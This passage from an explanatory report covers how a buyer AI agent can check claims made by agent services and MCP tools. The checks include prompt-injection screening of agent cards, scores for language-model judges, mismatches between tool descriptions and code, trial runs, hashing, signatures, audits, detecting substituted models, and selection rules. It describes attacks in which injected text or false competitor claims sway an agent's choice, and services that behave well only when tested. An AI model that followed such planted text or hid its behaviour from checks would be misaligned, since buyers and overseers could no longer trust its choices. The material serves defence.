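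The next check looks for contradictory statements. For example, a provider might declare that no other company receives the documents, then name another company's model as its translation engine. Simple rules can compare fixed answers, but finding a conflict with free text usually takes a language model. SECCARD includes a rough substitute that compares the words in an agent's general description with those in its skills. It would flag a weather assistant that offers cryptocurrency transfers, but not a subtle conflict about retention.

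If two statements contradict each other, at least one is wrong. The contradiction doesn't show which one, or whether the provider lied, since one may be left over from an earlier version of the service. The buyer can ask the provider which is correct and assume the less favourable answer until it hears back. A contradiction is much stronger evidence of an error than a lack of contradictions is of accuracy.

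### Screening the text

SECCARD's second layer looks for manipulation in two ways. Layer 2A applies fixed rules. It converts lookalike characters to ordinary letters and searches for seven kinds of warning sign:

- instructions to a model
- boasts and unsupported figures
- sensitive actions such as reading credentials
- suspicious web addresses
- hidden characters
- very long descriptions
- skills that don't fit the agent's purpose

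Each sign adds to a card's score. The rules label a card suspicious if it scores 3 to 7 and malicious if it scores 8 or more. They always give the same result for the same card, and prompt injection cannot affect them because they don't use a language model.

Layer 2B is a language model that judges what the text means. It reads the card's name, description, provider, addresses and skills, and labels the card benign, suspicious or malicious. The model has no tools or memory, so a malicious instruction in the card can corrupt the verdict but cannot trigger any other action. The system cuts the text off at 6 KB, which is long enough for over 95% of the public cards. A provider could hide an instruction after that point, so the buyer agent should read only the part that the model has checked.

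The Einstein card shows why the researchers use both methods. The rules rated it suspicious because it combined superlatives with an unsupported accuracy figure. The language models detected one sentence meant to influence the choice and rated the card malicious.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested nine models as judges on the 310 public cards from their survey. They counted the 28 suspicious or malicious cards as untrusted and the rest as benign.

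| Judge | Untrusted cards caught | Benign cards flagged | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 92.0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 96.4% | 44.0% | 17.9% |
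| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 17.8% |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 46.5% | 17.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 caught every untrusted card but flagged 129 of the 282 benign ones, so a buyer agent that rejected every card it flagged would turn away almost half of the honest providers. GPT-5.5 missed three untrusted cards and flagged 14 benign ones. Of the 28 untrusted cards, 27 were only suspicious, so the first column mostly measures how often a model agrees with two people about which marketing is too pushy.

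The researchers also planted attacks of all ten types in 60 benign cards, making 600 manipulated cards. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of these and flagged one of the 60 originals (1.7%). Mistral Nemo had caught 27 of the 28 untrusted public cards, but it caught only 33.7% of the planted attacks. When the planted text targeted the judge itself, GPT-5.5 caught 97% of the cards and Mistral Nemo caught 20%. So a builder can't assume that a judge that does well on one collection of cards will do well on another. The tests didn't cover a provider that runs the same judge privately and rewrites its card until it passes.

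### Why most alarms may be false

The share of alarms that are correct depends on both the judge and how common untrusted cards are. In the public collection, 28 of 310 cards, or about 9%, were untrusted. GPT-5.5 raised 39 alarms and 25 were correct, which gives the 64% in the table.

Now suppose only 1 card in 100 is bad and the error rates stay the same. A registry of 10,000 cards then holds 100 bad cards and 9,900 good ones.

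| Judge | Bad cards caught | Good cards flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 495 | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 4,524 | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82 | 69 | 54% |

GPT-5.5 is no worse at judging cards than before, but there are now many more good cards for it to flag by mistake. When bad cards are rare, a low false-positive rate matters more than catching the last few bad ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite therefore looks best here, although its 0.7% false-positive rate is based on only two false alarms and could easily be higher in another collection.

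A pass is more informative than an alarm in this example. GPT-5.5 would pass about 9,400 cards, 11 of them bad, so the share of bad cards would fall from 1% to about 0.1%. The check takes about four seconds per card, so it is worth running if the buyer can accept losing or reviewing the good providers it flags.

Open instructions to a model may be much rarer than 1 in 100. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) searched the code of 14,353 MCP servers for known patterns of hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none. This puts the true rate of such obvious cases below about 0.03%, though the search could have missed disguised ones. At a rate of 0.03%, and with GPT-5.5's error rates on the public cards, a buyer would see around 200 false alarms for each correct one. Li and Gao's simpler keyword screen of MCP servers had a similar problem, as most of the 18 servers it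 flagged were researchers' published demonstrations of such attacks.

### Comparing the description with the code

Text screening cannot test whether a plainly worded statement is true. If the provider publishes its code, the buyer can compare the two. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, define a mismatch as follows:

DCI(T) = (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim)

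T is the tool, Φ is what it does, and Ψ is the set of its effects on its surroundings, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. The labels "claim" and "act" stand for what the description states and what the code does. The symbol ∨ means "or", and ⊄ means "is not contained in". A tool is inconsistent if its function differs from the description in either direction, or if it has an effect that the description leaves out. Warning of an effect the code never has doesn't make a tool inconsistent.

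The researchers divide mismatches into seven types, which they illustrate with a file search tool.

| Type | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file |
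| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches by name |
| Heavy use of resources | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk first |
| Lasting change | Search local files by name | Opens the folder to all users |
| Data leakage | Search local files by name | Uploads the search term |

Their program, DCIChecker, finds each tool's description in the source code and the function that runs when an agent calls the tool. It follows that function's calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep, and lists sensitive operations such as network requests. It sends all this to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with one prompt to judge whether the description and code are consistent and then another to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers differ, even only on the type of mismatch, the program sends a third prompt for the model to weigh the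 reasons behind both and decide.

The method asks the model both whether a description and its code are consistent and whether they are inconsistent, because the wording of the question affects the answer. The researchers tested this on 400 pairs they had checked by hand. When asked only whether a pair was consistent, the model found just 47.2% of the mismatches. When asked only whether it was inconsistent, the model found all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false. The full method found 97.5% of the mismatches, and 4.0% of its alarms were false. It needed the third prompt for 38% of the pairs.

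The 97.5% detection rate is probably too high for ordinary use because the test used equal numbers of flagged and passed pairs. Among 200 pairs that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, the researchers found eight wrong alarms and five missed mismatches. In the full collection, it passed nearly eight times as many tools as it flagged. If 2.5% of those passed tools were also mismatches, DCIChecker overlooked about 380 and correctly found about 1,830, a detection rate of about 83%. Because this estimate is based on only five misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%. The equal split doesn't affect the 96.0%, which depends only on the flagged pairs.

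DCIChecker found mismatches in 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.93%) from 2,214 servers written in Python. Some tools had no description to compare, so the share among the 17,030 usable pairs was higher, at 11.20%. Mismatches appeared on 775 servers (35%), but 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the cases.

Overclaiming was the most common type, at 35.4% of cases. Undeclared effects, which are closest to the subject of a risk disclosure, made up 24.8%. That is about 470 tools, or just under 3% of the usable pairs. One reported example is a tool that is described as converting PDF files locally but uploads them to an outside company. Another is described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on an exchange, but places it immediately.

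Many mismatches between a tool's description and its behavior are probably innocent, though nobody has measured how many. Developers change code and forget to update the description, or describe features they still intend to build. One tool described as a local weather forecast actually looks up exchange rates, which seems more like a copying mistake than fraud. Whatever the developer's motive, a buyer can reject a tool that uploads the buyer's contracts.

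Cheaper code scanners are a poor substitute. Semgrep, a widely used scanner for unsafe code, flagged only 5 of the 197 mismatched tools in the hand-checked set. Semgrep was built to find flaws in code, not false descriptions, and the set also favours DCIChecker because its verdicts determined which pairs were included. Pattern scanners can be unreliable even at finding code flaws. When Kraishan checked a sample of his scanner's findings by hand, 93% of the warnings about loosely specified software components were right, but only 17% of the warnings that outsiders could run commands were.

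These checks all require the code, which Kraishan could obtain for only 66.3% of the 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry. Even when a remote provider publishes code, the buyer can't confirm that the provider's machines run that version. The code may also leave data retention unclear, since backups and server logs often depend on settings kept elsewhere. Most paid services don't publish any code. For those, the buyer can still check the description for contradictions and manipulation, try the service, or look for evidence from a third party.

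### Trying the service on harmless data

In a trial run, the buyer calls the service with data it could lose without harm and watches what the service does. If the tool runs on the buyer's own machine, the buyer can sandbox it and record every file it opens and every connection it makes. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes a scanner that gives tools synthetic files and compares the files they access with the scope implied by their descriptions and settings. In *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026), researchers planted a unique marker in a server's settings and found it in a tool's reply, even though the tool's description had understated what it would reveal.

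A trial can expose behaviour that a code check misses. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Reading the code exposed problems in both Python servers but in none of the seven JavaScript ones, while running the servers in a sandbox exposed problems in all nine. The difference may reflect the limits of this particular code reader more than those of code reading in general, but it is a reason not to rely on one method.

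A buyer using a remote service sees only what it sends and what comes back, but it can still set traps. For example, it could give the provider a dummy contract containing an email address that appears nowhere else. If a message ever arrives there, somebody has extracted the address from the contract. The buyer can also request the same translation a week later by its job number. If the provider sends it without receiving the contract again, the claim of zero retention is false. The provider may still be keeping the documents even if neither trap produces anything.

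A service that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. It may recognise one from obviously invented names, a new account or the same few documents every time. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that varies its tests. The system records a trusted tool's replies to a bank of up to 512 test inputs. Later, it sends the tool a random selection of those inputs and compares the new replies with the recorded ones. If the selection were always the same, an impostor would only have to answer those inputs correctly.

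Keeping the selection secret makes this much harder. Suppose an impostor copies the trusted tool on a share ρ of all inputs and behaves differently on the rest. The chance that m secret tests catch it at least once is:

P(detection) = 1 − ρᵐ

If the impostor behaves correctly on 95% of inputs, 20 tests catch it about 64% of the time and 60 tests about 95% of the time. These rates hold only if the impostor can't distinguish tests from real jobs. If it can, it behaves correctly on every test, and no number of tests will catch it.

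The buyer should therefore make trials look like ordinary work. It can write realistic dummy contracts, send them from the account it uses for real jobs, and keep mixing them with real contracts after it has chosen the provider. If a tool can delete or send things, the buyer should try it only in a sandbox, because a trial call has the same effects as a real one.

### Detecting changes

A service that passes every check may have changed a month later. To detect changes in the service's description, the buyer can store a hash of the approved version. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and changing "0 days" to "30 days" in the text produces a completely different hash. Before each use, the agent fetches the current description, calculates its hash and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, the agent stops using the service until it passes the checks again.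 *MCP-DPT* (2026) lists a tool, MCP-Scan, that detects changes to approved MCP tools in this way.

The hash should cover everything the buyer relied on, including the input schema, the annotations and the answers to its own questions. Every program that computes the hash must also prepare the text in the same way each time. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports that a recheck of 781 stored verdicts wrongly marked 34 as out of date because one program had removed surrounding spaces before hashing and the other had not.

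Applications don't necessarily make these checks for the buyer. According to *MCP-38* (2026), MCP clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed. Li and Gao found that the four applications they tested fetched updated descriptions without validating them. They also note that a common way of launching MCP servers automatically downloads the newest version if the user asks for "latest", so a buyer that installs a tool should specify an exact version.

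Bharti tracked the official MCP registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, 3.3% of the servers' descriptions and 11.9% of their full records changed. A buyer with 100 approved services might have to recheck about three descriptions a month, or 12 full records. Checking only the services that changed most in the past doesn't work well. When Bharti ranked servers by their previous changes, the top 5% included only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. He recommends rechecking a service whenever its hash changes, and occasionally checking the whole registry to cover new servers.

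Kraishan's figures look much higher because he counted only servers that had published more than one version and followed them for up to 11 months. Of these 8,900 servers, 51.1% changed their description, packages or address. In 40.6% of them, the meaning or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. The addresses of 370 servers moved to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a routine move from a takeover. The buyer should store the approved host as well as the hash, and treat a new host as a new service.

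The buyer also can't find some changes in the registry, because it holds only a description of each server, of up to 100 characters, and no definitions of individual tools. The buyer has to get those definitions from the server itself. They change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that 32.5% of the tools in servers' first versions had been modified by the latest version and another 22.1% had been withdrawn. The share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks, so the buyer also needs an approved alternative.

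How much a hash guarantees depends on who runs the code.

| What changes | Tool the buyer installs | Remote service |
|---|---|---|
| The description | The description's hash changes | The description's hash changes |
| The code, with different replies | The package's hash changes | Repeated trials may reveal it |
| The code, with the same replies | The package's hash changes | The buyer sees no difference |

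A buyer that installs a tool can hash the whole package and refuse to run any version with a different hash. It must also pin the versions of the package's dependencies. A remote provider can replace its code without changing the description, so the description's hash will stay the same.

Chen and colleagues measured how often tools' replies change while the version number stays the same. They sent the same inputs to 59 tools on 16 real servers 11 times over 11 weeks, and the replies of 7 tools changed. Three were weather tools with legitimate updates, and one recommended pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. The other three replied differently after the researchers reinstalled them, because a component they depended on had been updated. None of the changes was evidence of malice, but checking a hash of each tool's description would not have detected any of them.

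Repeated trials can catch some of these changes. Chen and colleagues gave an agent 16 tasks and secretly replaced some of its tools with versions that returned wrong values. Wrong values reached 15 tasks without ProbeID and 9 with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test inputs never triggered the altered behaviour. The benchmark scored every task as a success in both cases.

ProbeID compares only replies, so it cannot detect a tool that sends data elsewhere while answering correctly. If a translation provider starts storing copies of the contracts its customers submit, but doesn't change its translations or its description, neither the hash nor the repeated trial will show a difference.

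## Getting evidence the provider does not control

When a buyer's own checks can't confirm or refute a claim, outside evidence may come from cryptographic signatures, name registries, certifiers, hardware makers, researchers who test models, and other customers. The provider often pays for this evidence, which gives some of those who supply it a reason to be lenient.

### Signed agent cards

A2A providers can sign their agent cards, but the standard doesn't require it. A provider signs with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out the client's steps, which come down to these:

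1. Take the signature from the card and find the public key, either at a web address supplied with the signature or in a store of keys the client already trusts.
2. Remove the signature field and certain default values from the card.
3. Put the rest into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that every program works on identical text.
4. Check the signature against that text.

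Verification fails if somebody has altered the card since the provider signed it. According to the documentation for the agent framework AG2, an encrypted web connection protects a card only in transit, but a signature still works after the card has passed through a registry or been stored on a disk. Signatures therefore help against shadowing, an attack described by Ghumare in which somebody copies a trusted provider's card and changes only the address where agents send work.

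A client can still be fooled if it doesn't know beforehand which key belongs to which company. An attacker can write a card, sign it with its own key and supply the address of that key, and all four steps will succeed. Attackers may also take over an honest provider's website and replace its card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider this case especially serious because buyers already trust the provider. A signature exposes the replacement only if the attacker has not also stolen the signing key.

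Signing a claim takes almost no effort, so dishonest providers can do it as easily as honest ones. A valid signature is therefore no evidence that the claim is true, though it makes it harder for the provider to deny later that it made the claim.

### Names for agents

Identity schemes are meant to establish who a key belongs to. The best developed appears to be the Agent Name Service (ANS), which builds on the internet's domain name system. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a registration authority that checks whether an applicant controls a domain, then issues a certificate for one version of the agent and records the registration in a public log designed to expose later tampering. Every change to the agent's software requires a new version number and a new registration.

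A buyer agent can check the domain's web certificate, a matching fingerprint in the domain's records, and the entry in the log. The draft calls the result Bronze, Silver or Gold, depending on how many of these checks the buyer makes. The label describes only how thoroughly the buyer confirmed the provider's identity, but a language model could easily misread "Gold" as a judgement of the service.

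A basic registration is limited even as proof of identity. Courtney and colleagues begin with the example of a payment agent told to wire $50,000 to a supplier. The invoicing agent it deals with may be an impostor using a similar domain name. The minimum registration requires only control of a domain, so the impostor could register under its own. An official company identifier would help distinguish the supplier from the impostor, but including one is optional.

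The log also records only the version a provider declares. Courtney and colleagues give the example of a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. They leave proof of which software is running to future work, and they leave audits and reputation to other organisations.

The scheme's promoters have a commercial interest in it. Every ANS agent needs a domain, and the draft's first author works for GoDaddy, which sells domain names. Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, argued for the scheme in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, published in Fortune, which disclosed the company's role. Sine writes that ANS lets any business verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. The April draft does not support this, because a provider can run something other than what it registered. Sine also warns that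 a supplier could buy a purchasing agent and steer it towards the supplier's own products. ANS detects a change of control from signs such as a new domain registrant, so it could miss a buyer that acquired the whole company without changing the registration.

The Linux Foundation (2026) announced plans in June to launch ANS as an open standard. The newsletter Open Source Watch called the scheme "more of a roadmap than reality" and noted that it could take some control away from AI platforms with closed directories of agents. Critics of ANS may therefore have commercial interests too.

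A provider's name may not identify everything that handles the buyer's data. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, distinguishes a piece of software from a particular running copy of it, and asks what a service needs to know about a subagent that another agent has created. The translation company faces a similar question as a buyer if a correctly named provider passes the company's contracts to a subagent.

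### What happened to privacy seals

Certification goes further than verifying identity, because a certifier is supposed to examine the provider's conduct. Privacy seals for websites show how this can fail. From the late 1990s, websites paid organisations such as TRUSTe for a seal to display to visitors. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year.

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with a seal were safer. For about half a million of the most visited sites, he compared the certifiers' membership lists with ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages each address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

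| Group | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the sites that seek a seal are disproportionately those that deserve it least. He shows that a seal should raise a visitor's trust only if

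P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In his data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones had the TRUSTe seal, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less if it displayed the seal. The difference remained statistically significant after he controlled for traffic and type of site. It was smaller but still significant among sites with forms or downloads, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways.

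The study did not measure whether sites kept their privacy promises. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, so some of the 50 may have complied with everything the seal required. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of his findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Both his findings and TRUSTe's reply can be true, because a certifier can improve each of its applicants and still certify a group that is worse than average.

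BBBOnLine examined applicants in detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. Edelman concludes that the stricter seal had some positive value, but the evidence is thin, because it comes from only three untrustworthy sites and the difference was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, his estimate suggests the opposite, though again not significantly. The stricter review was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog when Edelman studied it, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

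TRUSTe's supervision after certification was weak. Edelman reports that TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and decided that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet and found no fault. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold 7.2 million users' details even though its privacy policy promised not to. According to the World Privacy Forum, 134 of the sites with faulty P3P codes were also TRUSTe members.

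In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the certifier TRUSTe. It alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013, and had misrepresented itself as a non-profit (FTC, 2015). TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, or less than $200 for each review it allegedly skipped. The law blog Inside Privacy noted that the order didn't address the companies TRUSTe had certified.

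Edelman suggests that websites kept paying for TRUSTe's worthless seal because some visitors were slow to learn to ignore it, so its respectable first members lent credibility to later ones. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was rated untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, although Edelman had to judge past members by their later behaviour. A buyer agent might also trust a seal for too long if its model learned the seal's reputation from old text.

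### Audits of AI services in 2026

The main schemes assess different things. SOC 2, the most familiar to American companies, is an accountant's report on a service's controls. The audit must cover security, but the provider chooses whether it also covers confidentiality and privacy. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies and risk assessments. A certificate shows that the organisation has a management process, but doesn't certify any particular product.

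AIUC-1 is closer to what a buyer agent needs because it was written for AI agents and combines a yearly audit with more frequent technical tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched it in 2025 and also offers insurance for agents. An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to be strict that TRUSTe lacked, but the provider is still its customer. No published study appears to have compared certified AI services with uncertified ones, as Edelman did for websites, so nobody knows whether these certificates identify safer providers.

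Provider C in the translation example has an outside audit. If this is a SOC 2 report that covers only security, it may contain little about whether C deletes contracts. The buyer agent probably can't check the report during the task, because companies usually share these reports only under a confidentiality agreement. Somebody at the translation company has to read it in advance and record which service and period it covers, and whether the auditor examined deletion from logs and backups.

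In ANS, a provider's optional "trust card" can refer to audit reports and compliance certificates, which a buyer agent could then find automatically. But Courtney and colleagues leave a standard format for these claims, and the accreditation of those who issue them, to future work. Until those exist, a program can find a certificate more easily than it can judge how far to trust it.

Buyers could fund the testing instead. SiteAdvisor did not charge the sites it rated or need their consent, so it had no fee to lose by giving a bad rating. A similar service could send dummy contracts to many translation providers and publish the results, though it too would miss providers that quietly keep the documents.

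### Showing which software is running

Attestation addresses the problem of a provider that changes its software after an audit. It relies on processors that can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which the rest of the machine is not supposed to be able to read. It works roughly as follows:

1. The hardware calculates a hash of the program when it starts.
2. The buyer sends a fresh random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old answer.
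3. The hardware returns the number and the hash, signed with a key that the chipmaker vouches for.
4. The buyer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version it trusts.

The buyer can then encrypt its contracts so that only the approved program can open them. If an auditor has read the code and confirmed that it never writes documents outside the protected area, the buyer has much better evidence about retention than a promise. The buyer can also detect changes to the program between audits, because a changed program has a different hash.

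Attestation proves only that certain software is running, which is of little use to the buyer if nobody outside the company has examined that software. The protection also covers only what happens inside the protected area, so it ends if the program sends the contracts to another company's model. The buyer has to trust the hardware too. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that somebody with physical access to a server could extract the signing keys of leading processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. This is a serious weakness because the provider or its data centre has that access.

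The provider has to adopt suitable hardware and usually pays for it. Zero-knowledge proofs are a purely mathematical alternative that would let a provider prove it ran a given model without revealing the model's internal values. But Cai, Shi and colleagues report in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that such proofs still required much more computation for large language models.

### Detecting a cheaper model

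Without attestation, a buyer can try to identify a model from its output. Cai and colleagues studied providers that advertise one model but secretly run another, such as a smaller model or a quantised copy, which stores the original's numbers less precisely to save memory. A provider might do this to cut costs or cope with heavy demand.

Asking a model what it is doesn't work well. Models often gave their family name and developer, but they answered questions about their size or quantisation correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also instruct a model to claim another identity. When researchers told three other models that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models usually identified themselves as LLaMA.

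Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise models by their writing. Earlier research had reported about 98% accuracy at telling unrelated models apart and about 80% for larger and smaller models in one family. But their classifiers told a model from its quantised copy with between 48.7% and 51.7% accuracy, about the same as guessing.

A statistical test can compare many replies at once. The researchers used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs a set of replies from the provider and another from a trusted copy of the advertised model:

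MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are replies from the provider, y and y′ are replies from the trusted copy, and k counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. E is the average over many pairs. If both sets come from the same model, replies resemble each other as much across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. The researchers shuffled the two sets together 1,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

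The test was set to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. With smaller models, it detected a quantised copy in less than 20% of trials and usually in about 5%, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. It initially did better with larger models.

A provider can make detection harder by swapping only some replies. If it swaps a share q of them at random, the formula implies that MMD² falls to q² times its value for a complete swap, so swapping one reply in five reduces MMD² to 4% of that value. The provider can also use the real model whenever a request looks like a test.

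An agent can get better evidence if the provider returns log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. But in March 2025, four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues listed did not return any, including Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock.

Newer work tries to detect partial swaps from text alone. This is difficult because honest providers also change a model's output, for instance by adding their own instructions or adjusting how randomly it picks words. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, relies on such settings tending to shift all the replies together, while a partial swap adds individual replies that look unusual for the advertised model. The method detected low rates of substitution with few queries and outperformed adapted versions of earlier tests, including one based on MMD. A buyer testing an A2A translation agent would still have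 less evidence, because the agent returns a finished document and may have edited the model's output.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited 17 widely used "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide access to well-known models. Customers use them because official access can be expensive or unavailable in their country. The audit compared them with the official services and found frequent failures in both usefulness and safety. It also distinguished deceptive claims about models from inconsistency, which matters because an unusual reply does not prove fraud. A buyer that needs a particular model can avoid much of this uncertainty by getting it directly from the developer.

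### Ratings and incident records

Customer ratings cost buyers little and are based on real jobs. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, lets agents read them in public registries. One registry gives each agent an identity, another holds client feedback, and a third records the results of checks by outside validators. Anyone can read the entries, so no marketplace can quietly delete a bad review.

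A public record can be full of false reviews. ERC-8004 bars an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can open another wallet and rate the agent from that one. The standard acknowledges that fake identities can inflate ratings. If a service has 40 genuine ratings that average three stars, 40 fake five-star ratings raise the average to four.

Requiring proof of payment makes fake reviews more expensive, but perhaps not by much. Ling and colleagues found that most x402 payments return to the payer through a loop or stay between linked wallets. A provider that pays itself gets its money back, along with a receipt it can use as proof of payment. A buyer agent should give more weight to ratings from customers it can identify independently, even if there are only a few.

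An agent can also keep its reputation after its behavior changes. ANS keeps an agent's domain the same from one version to the next, so a rating service can follow the agent's whole history. This stops a provider from escaping a bad record by releasing an update, but it lets a new version that stores documents inherit the good record of an old one that didn't.

Genuine ratings are also limited because customers can only report what they notice. Suppose a translation provider secretly keeps every contract it translates, and 1% of its 1,000 customers suffer a leak two years later. If one in ten of those customers traces the leak to the provider, the provider gets one bad rating, long after the other 999 customers have rated the quality and speed of their translations.

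Incident databases have the same gap. An agent can search them for documented leaks before each purchase, and finding one is a good reason to question the provider's claims. But a clean record may only mean that the provider is new, has few customers or has not been caught. In 2004, for example, Gratis Internet would have had a clean record, supported by a certifier's investigation.

### Which evidence fits which claim

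The table assumes a remote service unless it states otherwise. "No" in the last column means that nothing available can settle the claim.

| Claim | Best outside evidence | What remains uncertain | Can it be settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is read-only | Audited code, with attestation that it is the code running | Actions by other services it calls | Largely, and more easily if the buyer runs the tool and blocks changes |
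| We keep no data | An audit of storage, logs and backups, plus attestation where possible | Copies outside the audited system or made after the audit | **No** |
| We use the named model | Attestation that covers the model's files, or statistical tests against a trusted copy | Partial swaps, and closed models whose files outsiders can't examine | Sometimes, with attestation; **no** from text alone |
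| The service passed a stated safety test | A signed report from the tester that names the test, version and date | Whether the provider still runs that version | Yes for the past result; **no** for today's service without attestation |
| Your data stays in the EU | An audit of data centres and subcontractors | Copies or remote access elsewhere, since a fast reply shows only that some machine is nearby | **No** |

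## Setting the selection rule and the limits on use

The buyer agent still has to choose a service when even the best available evidence may not prove a claim. The agent's builder therefore has to decide in advance how it will weigh a low price against a doubtful claim, and how much harm a wrong choice can be allowed to do.

### Requirements, scores and the model's judgement

A firm requirement is a condition that no other advantage can outweigh, such as "keeps documents for no more than 30 days". An ordinary program can apply it, so persuasive wording has no effect. *AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that uses firm requirements for agents with different owners. An agent first discards candidates that are blacklisted, out of date, unreachable or insufficiently trusted, then ranks the rest by quality. In the researchers' tests, task scores fell by only 3.5% when 40%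 of the agents were malicious. The protocol also screens whatever the agents exchange, so the selection rule may explain only part of this result.

A provider can game a requirement by declaring whatever value passes, as websites did with Internet Explorer's cookie filter. In the translation job, requiring zero retention would remove Provider B, which says it keeps data for 30 days, and keep Provider A, whose claim to keep nothing is unchecked. The requirement is harder to game if it demands evidence, such as an audit that covers deletion.

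A weighted score lets strengths offset weaknesses, which suits things like price and delivery time. Providers can game it by inflating whichever part is easiest to inflate. Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016), in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, studied this in the US government's ratings of nursing homes, using data on 1,219 homes in California from 2009 to 2013. Each home started with one to five stars from an independent inspection. It also reported its own staffing and quality measures, gaining a star for each area that scored five stars and losing a star for each that scored one. A home with a three-star inspection could therefore reach five stars through its self-reported scores, and 125 did. The average profit per patient per day was $10.44 at three-star homes and $16.88 at five-star homes.

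The self-reported scores had a correlation of only about 0.2 with inspections in the same year. That alone proves little, because inspectors may look at different things. But patients' complaints also showed no significant difference in quality between homes with the same inspection rating, regardless of how many stars their self-reported scores had added. The researchers identified about 6% of the suspect homes as likely inflators. The government later changed the source of the staffing figures. According to *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes*, homes have had to submit data drawn from payroll records since 2017, and the star ratings now use these data. Payroll records are harder to inflate than questionnaire answers because the home has to pay the people listed.

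The builder can also leave the decision to the language model. The model can handle cases that no rule covers, but its choice can be swayed by the order and wording of descriptions and by what one provider writes about another. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) gave agents 72 pairs of competing software packages. In each pair, one package's description contained a false statement about the other, for example that its developers had frozen it. The statement contained no instructions, and the publisher made it under its own name.

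One agent chose the package with the false statement all 72 times. It did the same when the researchers labelled every description as its publisher's own words, and it chose that package 69 times when they attached a valid signature. On 13 other agents, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, with rates for individual models ranging from zero to almost 100%.

The researchers propose checking whether a publisher has "standing" to make a claim, meaning that the claim is about its own product. A program can often check this from the registry's records without knowing whether the claim is true. When used to filter descriptions, the check stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had succeeded without it and changed none of 348 honest choices. It would stop Provider A from winning the contracts by writing that Provider C had lost its audit, but it would not stop A from falsely claiming to keep no data,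 because A has standing to describe itself.

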